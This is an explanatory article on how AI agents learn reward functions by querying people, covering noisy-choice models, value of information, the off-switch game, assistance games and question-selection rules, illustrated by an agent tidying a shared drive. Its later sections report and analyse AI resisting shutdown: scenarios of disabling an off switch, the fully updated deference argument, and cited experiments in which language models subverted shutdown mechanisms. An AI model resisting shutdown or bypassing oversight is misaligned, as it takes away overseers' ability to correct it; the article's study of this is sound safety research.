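# How AI agents learn what people want by asking them, and what to do when the answers cannot be trusted

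## What does it mean for an agent to learn a reward function by asking?

Reward learning is a family of methods that AI systems use to infer what people want from what they say and do, instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. Some of these methods only observe people, while others ask them a question, or show them two attempts at a task and ask which is better, and then revise the system's estimate of what they want. Asking has older roots in decision analysis, where analysts interviewed people about their preferences before recommending a course of action, and a version of it is now part of how modern language models are trained.

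Suppose a user tells an AI agent to tidy her team's shared drive and free some space. The agent finds a 40-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened for fourteen months, named after a project that ended last year. The folder may be clutter, or it may hold the only copy of files that the user will need when the client comes back. The drive has no backup. The agent can delete the folder, leave it alone, or ask the user or a colleague who worked on the project. It can also check the log of who opened which file.

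An agent is a program that chooses actions on someone's behalf. A *reward function* is a rule that scores each outcome or course of action by how good it is for that person. For the folder, we need only two candidates. In the first, "needed", the user still needs the files, and keeping the folder scores one point more than deleting it. In the second, "clutter", she would rather have the space, and deleting the folder scores one point more. Real stakes would be unequal, since a lost contract hurts more than a crowded drive, but equal stakes keep the arithmetic short. Her instruction leaves open which candidate is right, so this is an *underspecified task*. The agent's *belief over reward functions* is the probability it gives to each candidate, for example 30% for "needed" and 70% for "clutter", given how long the folder has sat untouched. A *query* is any request by the agent for information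 about the reward function, and a *source* is anyone or anything that answers or supplies feedback, including the user and the access log.

Nobody can list every possible reward function for writing a good essay or walking naturally, so engineers train a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to approximate the reward function from human judgements. The approximation can miss a lot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model for the video game Pong using only comparisons from the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

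### Why designers learn rewards instead of writing them

Most work, unlike a game, doesn't come with a score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer would have to express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt tends to produce behaviour that earns a high score without satisfying anyone. Judging the result is much easier than writing the formula. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, describes how staff spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one that had learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator under an hour. The evaluators were the researchers themselves, and elegance is a matter of taste, so the example is better read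 as an illustration than as a measurement of how much comparisons help.

An agent could also skip the reward function and copy what people do, but copying can fail when circumstances change. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argue that the reward function is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task, because an agent that has it can work out new behaviour for a new environment. An agent that had only noticed the user deleting year-old folders would delete the contracts archive too, while one that had learned how she weighs free space against client files could decide what to delete on a drive it had never seen.

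### The forms feedback takes

The user can supply evidence about her reward function in several ways. She can compare two plans for the drive and pick one, or rate a finished clean-up from one to five. She can correct the agent by dragging a folder back out of the bin. She can tidy part of the drive herself as a demonstration. Or she can answer in words, for example by telling the agent to leave anything a client might ask for.

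These require different things of her. Demonstrations can be slow and difficult to give, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes in its survey of the field, and people cannot demonstrate some tasks at all. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In their robotics tasks, a model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, though in Atari games neither was consistently better.

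*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a single account of nearly all of these forms of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option corresponds to something the agent might do. In a comparison, the options are shown on the screen, while in a demonstration they are everything the person could have done. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, because the person could have let it continue, so whatever it was about to do probably had a low reward.

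As Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, however, the agent has to guess which options the person had when nobody has specified them. Say the user drags the folder out of the bin and back to where it was. An agent that assumes she could have archived it will infer that she prefers keeping it on the drive to archiving it. If she has no archive, she never turned that option down, so the inference is unfounded.

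### How one answer changes the agent's belief

People misread questions and click the wrong button, so an agent should not treat an answer as a fact. The standard model makes it a noisy choice. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two options, the probability that a source prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where β, the *reliability coefficient*, measures how closely the source's answers follow the true reward. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use the formula in this form. Take a reward gap of 1 in favour of A. A source with β = 2 picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), about 0.88. With β = 0 the gap drops out and the source is tossing a coin, at 0.5. With β = −2 the probability falls to about 0.12: this source usually names the worse option, so its answers still carry information, but backwards.

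The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise contests into scores. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. The model also fits what practitioners had seen in interviews. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, observe that people's answers are less reliable the closer they are to being indifferent between the options.

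Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so comparisons cannot reveal their absolute level. β multiplies that difference, so a careful person with a mild preference can look exactly like a careless person with a strong one. To learn how much the user cares, an agent has to assume how reliable her answers are or find out some other way.

Now the folder. The agent asks the user whether to keep it or delete it, and she answers "keep". Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply the prior probability of each candidate by the probability of that answer under it, then rescale so that the results add up to one. With β = 2, "needed" gets 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.264 and "clutter" gets 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084. The probability that she needs the folder is therefore 0.264/(0.264 + 0.084), or about 76%, up from 30%. The same word from a source of different reliability leads somewhere else:

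| β the agent assumes | Chance of "keep" if needed | Chance of "keep" if clutter | Belief in "needed" after "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 76% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30% (no change) |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 5% |

Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent with such a belief, if it must choose a plan using only what it currently knows, does best in expectation by optimising the mean of the candidate reward functions. Before the answer, the mean reward for deleting was 0.4 points higher than for keeping (0.7 − 0.3). After a "keep" from a source with β = 2, the mean reward for keeping is about 0.5 points higher. The answer reversed the decision, but whether that justifies interrupting someone also depends on how disruptive the interruption is.

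A known weakness of the formula is that it implies errors vanish as the difference between the options grows, whereas people press the wrong key at some steady rate whatever the question. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, even an overwhelming difference yields the right answer only 95% of the time, and no single reply can shift the odds between two candidates by more than a factor of 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). The user's "keep" would then raise the agent's belief to 70% instead of 76%. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) had given each type of question fixed error rates that did not depend on the difference at all.

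Large systems seldom carry out the full calculation. A neural network can represent far too many reward functions to keep a probability for each, so, as Jeon and colleagues point out, researchers approximate the update or use only the reward function that best fits the data. A single best guess takes less computation, but it gives the agent no measure of its own uncertainty, which it needs to decide whether to ask. Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this by training several reward models, usually three, and using disagreement among them as a rough measure of uncertainty.

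### Where the method came from

Decision analysts call this task preference elicitation. Their classic question, the standard gamble, asks a patient whether she would take a pill that cures a condition with some probability and otherwise kills painlessly. The interviewer varies the probability until her answer changes, and the probability at which it changes measures how bad the condition is for her. Chajewska and colleagues worked on prenatal testing, where the decision involved more than 70 distinct outcomes, far too many for such an interview. They also reported that a significant share of people gave inconsistent answers even after training. Their method starts from a probability distribution over what patients want, which could come from databases of earlier patients. It then asks the most useful question next, and stops once the expected loss from an imperfect recommendation is small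 enough. Boutilier's method also allows for noisy answers, penalizes each question, and plans whole sequences of questions instead of one at a time.

A parallel line of work, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell tried to do this from observed optimal behaviour, but found that many reward functions fit the same actions. One that scores everything equally, for example, fits any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir responded by keeping a probability distribution over the candidates instead of choosing one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, modelled the problem as a two-player game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first.

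Christiano and colleagues scaled up this approach in 2017. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on that model's rewards. In eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs, and the contractors who judged the results preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original with 175 billion.

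This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated through November 2026), it is now one of several training stages, which also include training on example responses and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the noisy-choice model, including β, to interpret human feedback.

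In RLHF, developers do most of the asking before the user arrives, and they ask other people. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values in general. A model trained this way may well have learned that people dislike losing files, but the labellers could not have told it whether this user needs this folder.

### Not asking, asking badly, and getting a bad answer

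The agent may not ask at all. If it is 70% confident that a folder is clutter and deletes it on that basis, then three times in ten it destroys something the user needed. Better sources would not prevent this, because the agent never consults one.

The agent may also ask a useless question. "Would you like a tidier drive?" gets a yes whether or not she needs the folder, so the two likelihoods are equal and the agent's belief stays at 30%. Jeon and colleagues give a similar example in a small grid world, where a person compares two routes to the same destination, one of which crosses a rug. The choice shows how the person feels about the rug but nothing about the destination. Choosing good questions automatically is hard. Christiano and colleagues picked the clips on which their reward models disagreed most, and in some tasks this did worse than picking at random. Clarke (2019), in *Active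 Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, investigated why and found that the benefit of actively choosing questions depended on how many comparisons the task needed and how often the agent produced behaviour worth asking about.

Even a good question can get a bad answer. The user may have forgotten what is in the folder, and the colleague may have his own reasons for wanting it gone. Sometimes the agent's behaviour misleads an honest judge. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The researchers fixed that case by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

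Asking more questions is a reasonable way to deal with honest, independent mistakes, because they tend to cancel out. It makes things worse when a source is systematically wrong and the agent does not know it. Suppose the user does need the folder, and the agent asks a colleague, assuming his β is 2 when it is actually −2. Two replies of "delete" lower the agent's estimate of the probability that the folder is needed from 30% to below 1%, so it deletes the files with far more confidence than before it asked.

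## When is a question worth its cost?

An agent should ask when it expects the answer to improve its decision by more than the question costs. Decision theorists call that improvement the *value of information*. It is the expected value of the best action after the answer, averaged over the answers the source might give, minus the expected value of the best action now. The cost includes the user's time and irritation and the delay to any work that depends on the reply, all measured on the same scale as the rewards.

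Suppose the stakes of deleting the folder on the shared drive are now unequal. Deleting it is worth +10 if the user wants the space and −20 if she needs the files, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The agent is 80% confident that she wants it gone. Deleting it without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent asks first and the user always answers correctly, it deletes the folder only when she wants it gone, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Her answer is therefore worth 4 points.

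Suppose she names the wrong option with probability e, whichever option is right. An agent that does what she says scores an average of 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e. This is better than deleting without asking only if e is below 1/3. If asking reduces the score by 1 point, e has to be below 1/4.

| How often she errs | Asking and obeying | After a cost of 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
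| Never | 8 | 7 | Ask |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4.6 | Ask |
| 30% | 4.4 | 3.4 | Ask only if the question costs less than 0.4 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 2.2 | Delete without asking |

An agent that can learn from an answer without having to obey it never expects to lose by asking a free question. If the user's error rate is 40%, the agent would delete the folder even after hearing "keep", so her answer is worth nothing but does no harm. If her error rate is above 2/3, the agent does better by doing the opposite of what she says. A user who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the agent knows which she is.

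An answer is also worth less when the agent is already confident. If the user always answers correctly, an answer is worth 4 points when the agent is 80% sure, 1 point when it is 95% sure and 0.2 points when it is 99% sure. If the agent loses 1 point for each question, it stops asking once it is 95% sure.

### Asking for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to asking permission. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U exactly. It can act at once, which stands for any way of bypassing oversight, including disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

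Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's belief. A perfectly rational human allows every good action and stops every bad one. In that case Δ is the smaller of two amounts: the expected gain from actions that turn out good, and the expected loss from bad ones that the human would prevent. For the folder these are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4, the same as the value of a perfect answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

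The result depends on the robot being uncertain about U. A robot that is sure of U gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human, and loses by waiting for one who might err. The result also depends on the human's decisions tracking what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would never do better by waiting. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the child doesn't, so the child shouldn't have an off switch.

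People fall somewhere between the rational adult and the toddler. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the human's approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions carry information, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

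Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if its designers make it as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The bell curve and the particular model of human error were conveniences. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both. They pointed out that when someone has only two options, any irrationality comes down to some probability of picking the worse one. The robot then needs just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

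P(good) × P(correct if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(wrong if bad) × average loss

which gives 8 − 12e for the folder. (The theorem as printed has the probability of a correct decision in the last term, but the proof has it right.) Separate error rates matter in practice. A user who approves every request never errs when deletion is right and always errs when it is wrong, so asking her is worth 8 − 4 = 4, exactly what the agent gets by not asking. Any cost of the question is wasted.

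In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg and colleagues represent an irrational person as someone trying to do badly, and that their robot never learns anyone's preferences. The first objection doesn't change the calculation for a yes-or-no decision, since a mistake and a deliberate bad choice have the same effect. The second is more serious, and Benavoli and colleagues addressed it by having the robot estimate the human's preferences from a set of her choices before deciding whether to defer. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did. They also proved that when communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers,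 even to a perfectly rational human.

### Why the calculation becomes intractable over many steps

Few real tasks consist of one question followed by one action. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that has to decide at every step whether to ask for feedback. An ordinary reinforcement learner sees a reward after each action, but this agent sees it only if it asks, and each query has a fixed cost c. The agent's score is all the reward it earns, seen or unseen, minus the total cost of its queries.

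The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. In principle, the agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the last round through every belief it might hold. If each of K machines pays 0 or 1, the number of possible beliefs over n rounds grows as n to the power 2K. One of the paper's experiments has six machines and 10,000 rounds, which gives about 10⁴⁸ beliefs.

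Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that takes the obvious shortcut of valuing only the next question stops asking too early, because one more observation seldom changes which option looks best. Suppose the agent can ask several colleagues about the folder, and each errs 40% of the time, independently of the others. Deletion is worthwhile as long as the agent is more than 67% sure that the folder is clutter. One "keep" answer lowers its confidence from 80% to 73%, so a single answer can't change its decision and is worth nothing. An agent that values questions one at a time would therefore never ask the first. But two "keep" answers lower its confidence to 64%, and it leaves the folder alone. Two answers are together worth 0.16 points, and ten are worth about 1.2.

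Standard exploration methods don't help either. They try actions that might turn out to be the best, but asking to see a reward never can be, because it always yields c less than taking the same action without asking. The best policy is known to ask for a while and then stop for good, since information is worth less when fewer decisions remain, but it is hard to decide when to stop.

For the slot machines, Krueger and colleagues proposed a "mind-changing cost" rule. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best machine to catch up with the best, and multiplies that number by c, the cost of one query. It queries only if the result is less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. The rule never quite outperformed the other methods, but it worked better across different query costs, partly because some of the other methods did not take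 the cost into account.

In tasks with many situations, the agent can't avoid some of them, and learning their rewards doesn't help it choose actions. Every game of chess, for example, begins from the same board, so learning how good that board is can't improve any move. One family of heuristics simulated whole runs in imagined environments to choose how many times to query each situation. Another estimated, for each situation separately, how much better the agent would plan if it knew the reward there. The simulations did better in two of the three test environments. In at least one of those two, the separate estimates earned more reward, but the penalties for asking outweighed the gain. The separate estimates did better in the third, a corridor with many unavoidable steps. When the penalty per question was high, never asking did remarkably well in one environment. The environments were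 tiny and artificial, and Krueger and colleagues warn against treating the results as a rigorous comparison.

### A robot that asks when the value passes a threshold

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, made the calculation cheap enough to run while a robot works. They first trained it on many versions of a task, such as driving for people with different tastes in speed and lane. For each version the robot learned a function Q(a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a now and acts well afterwards. With a new person, it starts out unsure which version applies. At each step it considers pairs of actions it could ask her to compare, and computes for each pair

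value of asking = Σ P(answer) × max E[Q(a) | answer] − max E[Q(a)]

where the sum runs over her two possible answers and each maximum runs over the robot's actions. If the best pair scores above a threshold, the robot asks about it. (The printed formula takes the maximum before averaging over versions of the task, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The accompanying text describes the order given here.) How to choose among possible questions is a subject of its own.

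The method assumes the robot will ask nothing more after this question, so it undervalues waiting to ask later. It also averages values calculated as if the robot will know the person's taste from then on, so it overestimates how well the robot will do later. Myers and colleagues suggest that these errors partly cancel, because the overestimate occurs mainly where a later question would settle the matter anyway. They support this with experiments but no proof.

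They compared the method with a robot that asked at random and one that asked whenever it was uncertain. Twenty-two people answered questions from a simulated car under all three:

| | Asks by value | Asks when uncertain | Asks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

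The comparison with the uncertain robot is the most informative. That robot asked whenever it was unsure, even if the answer couldn't change what it did next, so it kept repeating questions. Participants also rated the value-based car higher on four other measures, including how well it drove, but compared with the uncertain car, only the difference in the table's last row was statistically significant. In a simulated block-pushing task, with a program standing in for the human, the value-based robot again scored higher while asking fewer questions.

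The weak point is the threshold, which in theory is the burden of interrupting someone. Myers and colleagues instead adjusted it until the robot asked about as often as they wanted. They also assumed that people answer instantly, which a driver in city traffic may not be able to do.

### Assistance games

The car had one rule for asking and another for driving. An assistance game combines the two in a single policy. The human and the assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, as in the cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The off-switch game is a very small example. Asking a question is one of the actions the assistant can take, and everything the human does is evidence about the reward, even when she sees a deletion coming and doesn't stop it.

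The usual alternative, as in RLHF, is to learn a reward model first and then act on it. Such an agent has to collect all its answers before it is clear which decisions will come up, and it can't ask for more later. On the shared drive, it would have to ask the user about every kind of file in advance. An assistant playing the game could start by deleting duplicates and temporary files, which are clutter under any plausible reward function, and ask about the 40-gigabyte folder only if the drive was still short of space. It could compress the folder while it waited for the user's reply. Because it can plan to ask later, it has less reason to guess now or to ask everything at the start.

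This flexibility takes a lot of computation, because the assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that most earlier experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the human and the assistant repeat many times. The paper judges an assistant by how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy they could have chosen in hindsight, and it allows the human's preferences to change from round to round.

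### What if the agent is confidently wrong?

An agent uses its own belief to estimate the value of asking, so an error in the belief also affects its decision whether to ask. If the agent is 99% confident that the folder is clutter, it values a perfect answer at 0.2 points and doesn't ask, because asking deducts 1 point. But the 99% may be too high because the agent counted fourteen months without a visit as fourteen independent pieces of evidence. The agent can't detect that error from this calculation, and if the folder isn't clutter, the user loses 20 points.

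Carey (2017) raised this objection to the off-switch result in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. He constructed scenarios in which a programmer's error in the space of possible reward functions leaves the robot with no incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued that obedience should depend on something easier to get right, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on an entire set of beliefs about human values.

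Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a stronger version, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has wrongly concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips, and is unsure only about the colour. When its programmers try to switch it off, the off-switch argument says it should let them, because they know something it doesn't. But it could instead resist, find out the colour and then make the paperclips, which by its own belief is better than being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* had acknowledged a gap of this kind. In its model, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

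Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied in the same post. He said an AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. While it remains uncertain, it will act cautiously and ask permission. And if the reward function it settles on is slightly off, so that people get 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably still far better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops gathering evidence when the expected benefit no longer justifies gathering more, which can happen well short of certainty. A capable agent would foresee this and protect itself in the meantime. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten doesn't pick a winner, but identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a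 wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky on when learning stops, since the folder agent quits asking once it is 95% confident. But if its beliefs are well calibrated, it will then be wrong in only about one case in twenty, and it has already weighed that risk against the burden of asking. Russell's position therefore holds if engineers can give the agent a set of possible human preferences that includes something close to the real ones, and a sound model of how people's behaviour reflects them. Nobody has shown how to do that for human values in general, and the exchange gives no evidence that would settle whether it can be done.

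A robot can make a serious error without being nearly certain of what a person wants. In Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Her next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. A standard robot assumes she is simply building, so when she places a block at the side, it raises its belief in A from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b started below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2. A robot that begins more than two-thirds sure of B will therefore build B whatever she does.

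Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that interprets her moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted B and knew how the robot reasons would place her block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. She can then correct the robot whatever it believed at first, unless it had ruled A out. The proof assumes that people choose their signals perfectly and that every goal has its own signal, which they can send without penalty. Lazarski and Fisac checked the remedy by calculation on the two-shape example, so we don't know how real people would fare with such a robot. If the shape she wants isn't on the robot's list, she has no way to signal it.

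Benavoli and colleagues trace some failures of deference to how developers collect preferences. A user may care about both free space and client relations, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. If she has to choose, she may say "keep" on Monday and "delete" on Thursday. The robot treats this inconsistency as error and has less reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake. Their solution is to let people say that they can't compare two options, which data collection for language models generally doesn't allow. They proved that with such *incomplete preferences*, deferring to a rational human is again never worse than acting alone.

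That doesn't help once the agent is no longer uncertain, and for shutdown Benavoli and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A large bonus for obeying won't reliably prevent this, because the rewards from enough tasks can add up to more than any finite bonus. Instead, they have the agent first compare its options on whether they comply with the human's shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. This comes close to what Carey asked for, since obedience no longer depends on the agent being right about human values. The rule works because "shut down" is a clear instruction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that vaguer rules are much harder to rank this way, since a strict ban on killing might stop a robot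 from ever driving a car. The rule also takes effect only once someone gives the command, so an agent that is sure the folder is clutter can delete it before the user knows to stop it.

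## Which question should the agent ask?

Once an agent decides to ask, it has to choose a question. The agent tidying the shared drive could show its user two identical copies of a folder and ask which to keep. It could ask whether duplicate files bother her a lot or a little. It thinks the two answers are equally likely, but it will delete the duplicates either way. Or it could ask whether she still needs the 40-gigabyte folder, which it is 80% sure is clutter. Suppose she picks at random between the identical copies and answers the other two questions correctly.

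### Four ways to score a question

Researchers have proposed four main rules. Each rule scores every possible question, and the agent asks the one with the highest score. Below, q is an answer, P(q) is the probability the agent assigns to getting that answer, and R is the reward function.

The simplest rule is to ask the question whose answer the agent is least able to predict. It measures this by the entropy of the answer,

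H(q) = −Σ P(q) log₂ P(q)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a foregone conclusion.

Volume removal treats the belief as a cloud of candidate reward functions. Each answer shrinks the weight of a candidate according to how unlikely that candidate made the answer. The score is the share of the total weight that the agent expects to remove:

1 − Σ P(q)²

Information gain about the reward is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about R:

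I(R; q) = H(R) − E[H(R | q)]

Information gain about the best policy replaces R with π*, the best complete plan for what to do in each situation:

I(π*; q) = H(π*) − E[H(π* | q)]

The rules disagree about the shared drive:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Volume removed | Information about the reward (bits) | Information about the best policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two identical copies? | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
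| Do duplicates bother you a lot or a little? | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Do you still need the folder? | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Each of the first two rules gives the pointless question about identical copies the same score as the one about duplicates, and scores both above the question about the folder. The two rules always rank questions with two possible answers in the same order, because both scores depend only on how close the answers are to being equally likely. Information gain about the reward is highest for the duplicates question, which settles a fact about the user but can't change what the agent does, and only the last rule selects the question about the folder.

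### Questions people can answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that volume removal can choose questions people cannot answer. In their example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal has it ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because that splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell those speeds apart. They also proved that a question showing the same option twice gets the highest possible score. They believed the method had worked in practice because the software searching for the highest-scoring question usually failed to find it and settled on another.

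Information gain avoids this. The same quantity can be written as

I(R; q) = H(q) − E[H(q | R)]

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how unsure she would be of her own answer, averaged over the reward functions she might have. For the identical copies, both terms are 1 bit, so the score is 0. A question scores well when the agent can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily. But the agent computes the second term from a model of how people choose, so if it underestimates how hard she finds a question, it will ask it anyway.

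Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, with a program answering in place of a person. Depending on the task, the program gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers under information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. Offering "About Equal" as a third answer reduced these averages to 1.1 to 1.7 and 2.0 to 2.8. The robot also learned faster with information gain in all four tasks. But random questions produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so much of the difference in wrong answers comes from how hard the volume-removal questions were.

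They then tried both rules on people, 15 in two of the simulators and 12 with a real robot arm. In each task, a participant answered 30 questions, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the simulators, they also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the information-gain questions.

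### When to stop asking

The same paper has a stopping rule. Each question has a cost c(Q), in bits, and the agent keeps asking as long as the best available question satisfies

I(R; q) − c(Q) ≥ 0

An agent that values questions one at a time by their effect on a decision can stop asking too early. Valuing them by the information they provide avoids this, because on average the agent learns no more from an answer after hearing others than it would have at the start. Bıyık and colleagues used this property to prove that their rule is optimal.

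The proof compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions, but an agent that decides after each reply can do better. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the folder is clutter, each colleague errs independently 20% of the time, and each question carries a penalty of 0.2 bits. The first answer is worth 0.18 bits, so an agent following the rule stops. But if it asked and a colleague said "keep", its belief would fall to 50%, and a second answer would be worth 0.28 bits. An agent that asks once, and asks again only after hearing "keep", does slightly better on average than one that stops immediately.

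A bigger limitation is that the rule counts bits of information about the reward, whether or not they would change what the agent does. If each question carries a penalty of half a bit, the agent will still ask how much duplicates bother the user, then delete them as it would have done anyway.

### Questions that could change the plan

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons not to fix this by scoring questions directly on how much they reveal about the best policy. First, the agent would need a probability for every possible policy, and there are far too many. Second, the score ignores how much the choice between policies matters to the user. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the user would like the archive folder to be called "Old" or "Archive". Her answer would give it one bit of information about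 the best policy, more than the 0.72 bits from the earlier folder question, even if she hardly cares about the name.

Their algorithm, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), asks about the difference in total reward between policies that might be best. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the current belief and work out the best policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
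2. Find the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
3. Choose the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.
4. Ask it and update the belief.

When the agent has no questions left, it trains its final policy on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. In the shared drive example, every candidate policy deletes the duplicates, so they don't affect the difference in reward between policies, and the archive's name barely does. But deleting the folder instead of keeping it could be worth anything from −20 to +10, so the agent asks about the folder.

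Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone. The two routes that might be best both include the cherry and leave out the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

The savings were larger in two simulated tasks where a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of movement. After 20 ratings, the robots' regret, meaning how far they fell short of the best achievable reward, was:

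| How the robot chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
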